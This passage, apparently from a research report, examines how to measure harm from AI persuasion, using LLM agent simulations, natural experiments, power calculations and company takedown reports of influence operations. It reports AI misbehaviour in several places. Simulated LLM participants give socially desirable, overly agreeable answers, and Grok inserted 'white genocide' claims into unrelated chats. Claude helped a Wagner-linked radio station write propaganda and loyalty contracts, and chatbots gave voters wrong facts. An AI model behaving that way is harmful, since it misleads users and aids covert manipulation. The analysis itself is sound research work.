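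Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested their simulation more thoroughly than most, with ten runs, three language models and several networks, but they leave comparison with real-world data to future work. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for more robustness testing.

### Real people and simulated people

In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) ran a check that most simulations lack. They tried to persuade about 1,200 American adults to behave in more environmentally friendly ways, such as using less single-use plastic. Participants read a fixed text or chatted with an AI for up to five rounds, and they answered questions before and after.

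The researchers then put two groups of artificial participants, both played by a language model, through the same procedure. About 1,200 simulated participants had traits taken from the real participants, and 1,200 synthetic participants had profiles generated by a program. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants, which does not match three groups of this size.) The artificial participants did not talk to each other, so the study tests how individual agents respond to persuasion, not how a network of them behaves.

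All three groups went through the same persuasion, but the real people hardly changed. The table gives the average changes that Doudkin and colleagues report for three of their measures, as a percentage of each scale's maximum.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated people | Synthetic people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
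| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The simulated people changed about eight times as much as the real people on sustainable consumption and between three and four times as much on climate policy, so no single scaling factor could correct both results. After a short chat, the simulated people also reported much lower past plastic use, which a chat cannot change. The real people's answers stayed almost the same. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the language model was giving the socially desirable answer.

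The synthetic people were also a poor guide to which strategies would work on real people. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers had tested seven persuasion strategies in 15,000 synthetic interactions and kept the four that seemed most effective. These four had almost no effect on real people, apart from a small rise in good intentions when a personalised chatbot asked them to imagine their future selves. Nobody knows whether the rejected strategies would have worked better.

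Across the four strategies, changes in the synthetic people's reported plastic use had a correlation of −0.97 with changes in the real people's, so the strategies that appeared to work best on synthetic people appeared to work worst on real ones. However, a correlation across four points is unreliable, and the real people's results differed so little between strategies that their ranking may be mostly chance.

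This is one study of one short session, on a subject where people have settled habits. Chatbots have had much larger effects on real people in other experiments, including those on petitions and college fees, and the gap between real and simulated people might be smaller there.

### Why simulated people are easier to persuade

One likely cause is that language models are agreeable. Their developers train them to be helpful, and when a model is asked for its new opinion after reading an argument, the request itself may prompt it to change its opinion. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed other users' early likes and dislikes more readily than humans do. Agents also read every post the program gives them, whereas real users scroll past most of their feeds.

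Another likely cause is too little variety among the agents. Reviews cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that agents drift towards an "average persona", and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises the same concern. A profile with an age, a job and a few hobbies leaves out most of what makes someone hard to persuade, such as habits, loyalties and past arguments. Adding real detail seems to help, since on consumption and climate policy the simulated people were closer to the real people than the synthetic people were.

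Simulations can also hide harm when their agents are too similar. In a simulation by Weisbuch and colleagues, eight unusual agents out of 200 were enough to change the outcome, and a swindler needs only a few unusually trusting victims. If every agent is close to average, a simulation may show a mild effect on everyone and miss the few people who would lose their savings.

Language models are also trained on a great deal of social science. Larooij and Törnberg warn that behaviour which seems to emerge from a simulation may be copied from published findings. A model playing a participant in a persuasion study may give answers that match the usual results of such studies because those results were in its training data.

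The same problems affect safety tests in which a language model plays the person being persuaded, such as OpenAI's MakeMeSay game. Akbulut and colleagues note that such tests are only as informative as their simulated users are realistic.

### Calibration, familiar patterns and prediction

Researchers use "validated" to mean three different things. One is calibration, or adjusting a simulation's assumptions until its output fits data the researcher already has. With language models, this usually means rewording the prompt until the agents seem plausible, according to Larooij and Törnberg.

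Two simulations can fit the same data equally well and still give different results for whether a persuader has any effect. Suppose a survey finds that the public is divided into two camps. Under the 1/(2d) rule, any tolerance between about 0.17 and 0.25 produces two camps, so tolerances of 0.18 and 0.22 fit the survey equally well. Yet a persuader at 0.80 can move an agent at 0.60 if the tolerance is 0.22 but not if it is 0.18.

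Matching known patterns means showing that a simulation produces a familiar pattern, such as echo chambers, where agents mostly hear from others who agree with them. A match shows that the simulation's mechanism could explain the pattern, but other mechanisms might explain it just as well. The evidence is even weaker when the agents are language models, because their training data probably includes descriptions of echo chambers.

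Predicting new data is the hardest of the three. The researcher fixes the simulation before comparing it with data that played no part in building it. Larooij and Törnberg describe a shopping simulation in which researchers gave agents part of real Amazon customers' purchase histories and checked whether the agents went on to buy what those customers had bought. The best test for persuasion would be to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Older experiments are less useful because their results may have been in the language model's training data.

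It also matters whether a simulation predicts people's opinions or how those opinions change. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that the makers of a platform called AgentSociety compare its output with two large opinion surveys. That comparison tests only whether the agents hold realistic opinions. In the study by Doudkin and colleagues, synthetic people's environmental intentions started fairly close to real people's, at 67 percent of the maximum compared with 71 percent. After the persuasion, the adjusted figures were 84 percent for synthetic people and 72 percent for real people.

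### What simulations are useful for

Simulations are good at showing how something could happen. Few people would guess without one that a handful of open-minded agents could merge two camps, or that moderators who argue with the majority could increase polarisation. These results are hypotheses that researchers can then test on real data or volunteers. Larooij and Törnberg think simulations with language models may be most useful at this early stage of research.

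Agent-based simulations can also explore spillovers, which lab studies leave out. Suppose a chatbot changes the minds of 1,000 people, and each person persuaded goes on to persuade 0.2 others on average. Those 1,000 persuade 200, who persuade 40, and the total approaches 1,250. If each person persuades 0.8 others instead, the total approaches 5,000. A lab study that counted only the original 1,000 would miss a fifth of the effect in the first case and four-fifths in the second. Researchers can add complications to a simulation, such as friends who hear the same argument from several people, and see which networks spread it furthest, but they cannot learn from the simulation whether the right number is 0.2 or 0.8.

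Researchers can also use simulations to work backwards from a claim. If someone warns that ten accounts could swing an election, a researcher can vary the assumptions to find out how persuadable voters would have to be, and how many posts they would have to read, for that to happen. If most voters would have to change sides after reading a few posts, the warning is implausible. The bias of language models can help here. If a campaign does little damage among agents that are too easy to persuade and read everything, it is less likely to succeed with real people, provided that the simulation represents the few people who are most vulnerable.

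No simulation can yet be trusted to estimate the size of the real harm. That would require realistic values for exposure, persuasion, persistence and behaviour, which researchers lacked in the first place. Running a simulation more times reduces the random variation between runs but not the error from a wrong tolerance.

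## Natural experiments

A natural experiment treats a real event, such as an outage or a ban, as if researchers had randomised it. Researchers can then sometimes measure what a simulation has to assume, including whether people vote or miss a vaccination, without deceiving anyone. They have already used several AI-related events to study how much code programmers publish and how many articles a propaganda site puts out, but nobody has yet used one to show that a chatbot changed votes.

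### Difference-in-differences

An unplanned change can substitute for random assignment if whatever determines who it affects is unrelated to the outcome. For example, if a power cut disables a chatbot in one region, the cause of the cut is unrelated to how people there meant to vote.

Few changes are that clean, and the affected and unaffected groups usually differ from the start. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

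*effect = (treated group after − treated group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)*

Suppose a country blocks a chatbot that has been spreading doubts about a vaccine, and the share of parents who refuse the vaccine falls from 12 to 9 percent. In a neighbouring country with no block, it falls from 8 to 7 percent. The estimated effect of the block is (9 − 12) − (7 − 8), or −2 percentage points. The neighbour's lower initial refusal rate does not affect this estimate, because the calculation compares only the changes within each country.

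The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that refusals would have fallen equally in both countries without the block. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe the first country without the block. If its health ministry launched a vaccination drive in the same week, the 2 points include the effect of the drive. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the change. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but they could still have diverged afterwards for other reasons. Researchers also look at outcomes that the change should not have affected.

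*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used this method on the 2026 primaries. Between April and May, the political share of Claude conversations rose from about 0.4 to 0.5 percent in eight states that held primaries in May, and barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Conversations about geopolitics and personal finance did not rise similarly, and only two of 210 topics rose more than politics. The estimated increase of about 0.1 percentage points is probably too low, because Google searches about primaries were already climbing in the eight states in April. The study measures how elections affect chatbot use, but evidence of persuasion harm would need to measure how chatbots affect people's views.

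### Bans, launches and updates

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release a new version of their software. The difference then disappeared. Developers who listed no organisation showed no drop, and broader measures of coding activity did not clearly change.

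One likely reason for the quick recovery is that Italians got round the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) looked at searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. In the first working week of the ban, Google's 0-to-100 index of these searches was on average 20.6 points higher in Italy than it would have been without the ban. The choice of comparison group is another difficulty. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian developers with those in France and Portugal, and notes that the three countries may have different kinds of users, which could bias the result.

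These studies measured work, and effects on beliefs would be harder to study. Suppose 10 percent of Italians used ChatGPT and half of them evaded the ban, so 5 percent of the population lost access. If the share of those people who held some opinion then changed by 2 percentage points, the national figure would change by only 0.1 percentage points. The ban also removed any benefits of ChatGPT, such as correcting false beliefs, so the study would estimate the net effect of harms and benefits.

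People with access to a source don't always use it, either. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe a 2019 experiment in which Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen Chinese internet users a way around censorship. Access alone did not make people seek out uncensored news, and their political beliefs changed only when the researchers also encouraged them to use that access.

An outage has the same weaknesses and is usually much shorter. It also tends to affect all of a chatbot's users at once, so they can only be compared with non-users or users of a rival product, who may differ from them in age, education and politics. A few hours without a chatbot could affect a decision made in those hours, such as a vote on election day, but would do little to undo months of gradual influence.

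If a company releases a chatbot in some countries months before others, the late countries can serve as a comparison group. Without a late group, researchers need another comparison. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) used the previous year. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum and compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment from −1 to 1 according to whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

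After the launch, liberal users' comments moved 0.003 further to the left and conservative users' comments 0.003 further to the right. Because most comments score close to zero, Wang and colleagues calculate that even this small shift would put a median comment among the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Comments also became less hostile.

Americans voted in midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT launched and had no midterms the year before, so a change in how people argue after an election could look like an effect of ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues ran several tests that they think make this unlikely. They also found that the polarisation came mainly from people who seldom commented, and that these people's comments showed more signs of AI writing after the launch. But the detector they used to measure those signs is crude. It gave the average comment a 29 percent chance of being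 human, even though three of the four three-month periods in the data predate ChatGPT.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that AI-assisted comments tend to echo the post they reply to. Someone who lets ChatGPT write her reply may therefore post something more extreme than she believes. The study is evidence about what people publish, and their opinions or votes may not have changed.

A sudden change to a chatbot already in use would be closer to the harm people fear. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. The change had a clear start and message, but measuring its effect would require surveys of the same Grok users before and after, and a comparison group that had not heard the claims. The episode made the news, so many people who never used Grok heard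 about it, and Grok's users also heard the claims criticised.

### A propaganda site adopts a language model

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a change inside an influence operation. The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet and listed journalists who did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, revealed that the site belonged to a Russian operation. Most of its articles came from other outlets and probably served as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story's claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

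Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. From that day, it reworded the articles it took but kept their facts, quotations and pictures. One of the reworded articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover notes showing that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards the US government, or for text that favoured Republicans. Wack and colleagues had downloaded a nearly complete archive of the site before it was exposed, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

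Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published unusually little in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. The operators also had the model score articles from other outlets for importance, which may have saved them time in choosing what to rewrite.

To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a program that finds groups of words which tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates what share of an article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy:

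*H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)*

Here p₁ is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, and so on. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The average entropy rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, an increase of about 55 percent.

Wack and colleagues take this as a sign that the site covered more topics. But an average over articles measures how many topics a typical article mixes. A site with 28 articles, each on a single, different topic, would score 0. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. The model could translate Russian state media and add a slant to mainstream articles, so the site no longer depended on a few outlets that already had the intended tone.

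A second program scored articles from June and October for particular subjects. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which could have changed any news site's coverage. But the increases for guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues adjusted for how much each article discussed Israel or Ukraine.

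Finally, they tested whether the rewritten articles were still persuasive. They showed 880 American adults, recruited through Prolific, articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and asked how far they agreed with each article's main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. Those from before the switch raised it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the result depends a good deal on which ones they happened to draw.

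The study has no comparison group, so it provides only the first bracket of the difference-in-differences formula. The second would have required data from a similar propaganda site that kept copying by hand. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. If its managers also hired staff or raised their targets that September, AI accounts for less of the increase in articles.

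The study measured production and acceptance among paid readers, but not how many real people read the site, whether any of them changed their minds, or what they did next. If each article kept the same audience and the same effect, 2.4 times as many articles would do 2.4 times the damage. But if most of the articles were only background for the invented stories, extra ones might do little except make those stories look more respectable.

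### Chatbots and voters in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published study identifies an effect of chatbots on votes in the US midterms held a month earlier. There is good evidence, however, that voters used chatbots. A Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* found that about half of American adults now use them, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than one in 20 American Claude conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the late-September level. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about one in 50,000 in September, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races, ballot measures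 and other contests with little publicity.

A chatbot has the best chance of changing a vote in those contests, since many voters have no party loyalty or news coverage to rely on. In a better-known race, the Los Angeles mayoral primary, a liberal Democrat asked Claude how to keep a Republican out of the top two places (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced. Nobody can know how the woman would have voted without the advice. To measure the effect of such advice, a study would need thousands of voters like her and a comparable group who had not asked.

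NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT and called it "a people pleaser." Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may reinforce a person's existing leanings, leaving them more confident without having learned more. If that is the main effect, vote totals would hardly change, and a natural experiment based on election results would miss it. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots also got voting facts wrong, and an error such as a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting without persuading them of anything.

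Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran the closest randomised test around a real vote, reported in *BallotBot*. In the weeks around the November 2024 election, they assigned Californian voters to research ballot measures with either a chatbot that had access to the official voter guide or a digital version of the guide. The chatbot made people better at answering detailed questions. Because it was built to inform, the experiment can indicate the benefits of a helpful chatbot but cannot show what a slanted one would do.

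*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the moment the 2024 presidential result became known as a natural experiment. Politics took up a larger share of AI conversations inside and outside the United States, and hostility between political camps jumped by 0.55 points on a scale from 0 to 3. As with the primaries, the study shows that the election changed what people typed into chatbots.

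To measure how chatbot use affects votes, researchers would need a change in chatbots that reached only some voters. If a company updated its model halfway through early voting, researchers could compare its users who voted before the update with those who voted after, using a rival chatbot's users who voted on the same days as a control group. Ballots are secret and companies hold the conversation records, so researchers would have to recruit voters willing to share their chats and say how they voted.

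### Russian accounts in 2016

Researchers have already done something similar for social media. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 presidential election but were run by an organisation with close links to the Russian government (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*). The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April and the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. With the users' consent, the researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from every account they followed and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

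Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the campaign's posts, but 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user's feed contained none. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

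Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved further towards Trump since April. This is close to difference-in-differences, with each person's earlier preference as the baseline. They found no sign that the campaign had worked. They estimate that the posts changed Trump's vote among these users by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

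They compare this with Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. The comparison needs two adjustments. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of about 0.39 points would have closed the gap. But only about 21 percent of American adults used Twitter. If the true effect on them was 0.78 points, the top of the interval, and they were as common in Wisconsin as nationally and as likely to vote as other adults, the effect on the whole electorate was about 0.16 points, less than half of what was needed in Wisconsin. That would have been enough in Michigan, which Trump won by about 0.23 points, but Hillary Clinton needed to win several more states, not just one.

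The study was not randomised, and Eady and colleagues say their estimates may not be causal. People chose whom to follow, and those choices reflect their politics. Someone who already preferred Trump in April also could not move towards him on the main measure, which could hide an effect in a largely Republican group. Another analysis that adjusted for each person's starting preference gave much the same answer. The researchers could see which posts were available in a person's feed but not which ones the person read.

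The results for opinions leave more room for an effect. Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation. Velez and colleagues' hidden chatbot campaign had an effect of 0.034, about a sixth of that size, so Eady and colleagues could have missed an equally large effect from the Russian campaign.

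The study has further limits as a precedent for AI. It covers only one platform and leaves out Russian hacking and any loss of trust in the election after the campaign became known. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded. The posts were also short messages that people came across by chance, mostly because someone they followed had shared them, whereas a chatbot can argue at length with a person who has asked for its opinion.

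### How many people a study needs

Most of these studies looked for effects that may be far too small for them to find. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level, which means accepting a one in 20 chance of reporting an effect when there is none. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

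*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The baseline p is the share of people who would vote a certain way without the treatment, and d is the effect. If p is one half, the formula reduces to 3.92 ÷ d². For an effect of 5 percentage points, that is 3.92 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,600 people.

The table also shows what each effect would amount to in a state with 3 million voters if it applied to all of them. The two smaller effects come from multiplying a 5-point lab effect by deflators of 14 and 1 percent.

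| Effect on vote share | People needed per group | Votes changed among 3 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 150,000 |
| 0.7 points | 80,000 | 21,000 |
| 0.05 points | 16 million | 1,500 |

An effect a hundredth as large takes ten thousand times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

Natural experiments often need even more people. If only one in ten people in the affected area talks to the chatbot, a 5-point effect on those people becomes 0.5 points for the area, and the number needed rises from about 1,600 per group to about 160,000. People in the same state also share the same news and candidates, so a million voters in eight states provide much less information than a million voters scattered at random. Knowing how people voted last time reduces the number needed, since it accounts for much of the variation between them. If it accounted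 for three-quarters of that variation, a study would need only a quarter as many people.

In the hidden-persuasion experiment, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 1 percentage point on the hypothetical basic income vote, with a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to 3.7. At that precision, the comparison of 2,566 people had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 3.8 points or larger. If the true effect was 1 point, the chance was about 11 percent, and raising it to 80 percent would have taken roughly 37,000 people. Their attitude scale was more sensitive, so they could detect a small shift in opinion but not in votes.

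A study with an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect will usually miss it, so a null result from such a study is only weak evidence against the effect. The confidence interval is more informative. It makes a shift of 10 points very unlikely, when a single open conversation produced a shift of 21 points, but it is compatible with a shift of 2 points. Low power also distorts positive results. In this comparison, an estimate had to reach about 2.7 points to be statistically significant, so if the true effect was 1 point, any significant estimate in the right direction would have been at least about 2.7 times the true effect.

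An effect too small to detect may still decide an election. In the state with 3 million voters, a chatbot that moved the vote by 0.05 points would switch 1,500 votes and overturn a lead of just under 3,000. To detect that effect with simple random groups, researchers would need 32 million people, more than ten times the state's electorate. Few elections are that close, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will be, and a company whose chatbot favours one party everywhere would influence every election, including the close ones.

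## Takedown reports and incident records

Eady and colleagues could study the Russian accounts of 2016 only because Twitter had already identified them. Much of what the public knows about propagandists' use of AI comes from similar investigations, which companies describe in takedown reports. OpenAI relies on such investigations, rather than a capability threshold, to manage persuasion risk. But some evidence is lost at every stage between the first tip and the published report.

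### From a tip to a published report

A case usually begins with an alert from the company's detection systems or a tip from outside. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence cases. One began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and another with a tip from OpenAI. The record therefore omits any operation that neither the company's systems nor outsiders notice.

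AI companies are especially likely to miss operations that run models on the operators' own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user returned about two weeks later and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on it. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run privately.

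An AI company investigating misuse can read the prompts but loses track of the text once someone posts it elsewhere. The social media platform where it appears can count viewers, often without knowing whether a model wrote the text or which one. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who had used 29 Claude accounts to invent at least 1,500 headlines and 300 news stories for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Matching videos appeared on several channels, but the investigators could not trace where all the material went, so its total audience is unknown.

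Operators' own figures are poor evidence of persuasion because they can include fake activity. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics recorded figures in the millions for one official's account, but it also ran about 1,000 fake accounts and let its users set how many artificial views each target should receive.

Investigators then try to work out who is responsible, and they often find the contractor but not the client. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who had paid for the articles. Without knowing the client, investigators struggle to tell what the operation was meant to achieve, let alone whether it succeeded.

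Removing a network after two weeks protects the public, but nobody will know what audience it would have had after a year. Removal can also hide evidence from other investigators. According to the user in the Takaichi case, platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI's later search probably found only some of the campaign's posts. Removal does not always end the operation, either. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, went quiet on Meta's platforms for more than a month early in the year, then returned in March with messages aimed at Hungary's election.

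Finally, the company decides what to publish. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so those cases cannot show what a typical operation looks like. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) covers far more campaigns but gives most of them two sentences. One entry from May, on 5,090 YouTube channels linked to China, gives their languages and general subject but no audience figures. A separate publication, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes how attackers use AI, so readers cannot tell which of the removed channels used it.

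Companies may also have a stake in what they publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) exposed Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and others that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, which is a reason to want outsiders to check the evidence. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the company acknowledged that the debate over data centres is legitimate and that the posts had little reach.

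### Three operations

The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from elsewhere. One article called Germany's former governing coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light".

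ChatGPT played a fairly small part in the operation. Operators in Russia used it to write posts and replies promoting the institute on five platforms, and to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. ChatGPT did not write the website's articles. Meta, which investigated after OpenAI shared information, found that the operation had also used AI to create faces and videos of analysts who did not exist.

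Meta and OpenAI reported different audience sizes for the operation. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts, with about 200 followers on each platform. OpenAI found that the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each. Meta's follower counts may understate exposure on its own platforms, because the operators spent about $6,400 on adverts there. Chen and colleagues' adverts on Meta reached about 73 accounts per dollar. At that price, $6,400 would reach about 465,000 accounts, though prices vary by country and most people scroll past adverts.

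A second Russian operation came close to an accidental experiment on exposure. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The tweets were not identical and were not randomly assigned to accounts, but the comparison supports OpenAI's conclusion that the accounts' existing audiences mattered more than the use of AI.

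In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help run the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a station that All Eyes on Wagner says Wagner created and funded. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to dismiss. It refused when asked to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

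This operation already had an audience, and AI let a small staff produce more for it. Anthropic gives no listening figures. It removed the account, but that does not take the station off the air, and the staff could switch to another model.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic compare operations like these using the Breakout Scale, which sorts them by how far they spread beyond the accounts and communities where they started. Ben Nimmo, who later investigated influence operations at Meta and OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

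| Category | What it takes to qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Stays in one community on one platform | Batches of 50 fake grassroots tweets about Kenyan politics |
| Two | Spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms but stays in one community on each | LKM Company's fake news sites and their X accounts |
| Three | Spreads to several communities on several platforms | Rybar's posts on X and Telegram |
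| Four | Mainstream media outside social media repeat it | Radio Lengo Songo's broadcasts and the local news outlets that carried them |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | DC Weekly's false story about yachts, which members of the US Congress repeated |
| Six | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The Russian accounts of 2016, which got Americans to attend real rallies |

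OpenAI and Anthropic assigned the ratings in the first four rows. The examples for Categories Five and Six come from applying Nimmo's definitions to older operations. Neither company's 2026 reports include a rating above Category Four.

Investigators can apply the scale quickly because it depends mostly on things they can observe from outside. But a higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI put a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader at the low end of Category Four because some Argentinian news sites had published its articles. The campaign's typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. Rybar's operation was in Category Three, although one of its tweets had more than 150,000 views.

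Categories One to Five depend only on where a message appeared and who repeated it, so they do not measure whether anyone believed it. A journalist may repeat a claim to readers who all reject it. Category Six comes closer to measuring harm, but a call for violence qualifies even if nobody acts on it. The 2016 accounts would get the top rating, yet Eady and colleagues found no sign that the accounts had changed how people voted.

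### Whether low engagement means low harm

Most of the operations in these reports attracted little attention. The operations that companies catch may differ from those they miss, so we can't conclude from the reports alone that AI propaganda does little damage.

Many of the operators in takedown reports were caught through their own mistakes. LKM Company's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Iranian propagandists hid behind virtual private networks but told Claude which institutions they worked for. A scammer in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave "scammer" as his occupation. More careful operators would be harder to find, and some may also be better at persuasion.

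Suppose 80 clumsy operations reach 1,000 people each and 20 skilful ones reach a million each. If investigators catch 60 percent of the clumsy operations and 10 percent of the skilful ones, their reports will describe 48 clumsy operations and two skilful ones. The typical operation in those reports will have reached 1,000 people, but the 50 that investigators missed will account for about 90 percent of the total audience.

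The bias could also run the other way, because a popular operation gives journalists, users and rival companies more chances to notice it. The operations nobody catches may mostly be too small to attract attention. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low engagement is evidence of early detection as much as of weak propaganda.

Operators' internal records can help because they also cover posts that no platform removed. In one of the Chinese user's updates, a unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. The low figure is believable because someone reporting to superiors has little reason to understate success. It is better evidence that the propaganda was weak than engagement on the posts OpenAI found, though it comes from only one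 unit, whose member carelessly pasted its reports into ChatGPT.

Audience size is also the wrong measure when an operation targets individuals. The same user described spreading a fake obituary of a Chinese dissident and filing thousands of complaints to get another dissident's X account restricted. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had been sent, but X had restricted the account. In another case, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist, imitate him and talk politics with his contacts. The group also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Anthropic rated this operation only Category Two, but someone in Iran who confides in an impostor could be in danger even if nobody else sees the conversation.

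### Estimating how many operations nobody caught

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could estimate how many influence operations exist, using two investigators in place of two catches:

*estimated total = first investigator's finds × second investigator's finds ÷ shared finds*

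If one investigator finds 20 operations, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. The first investigator found 5 of the second's 15, or a third, so the estimate assumes that the first investigator's 20 are a third of all operations. The two lists contain 30 different operations, which leaves an estimated 30 that neither investigator found.

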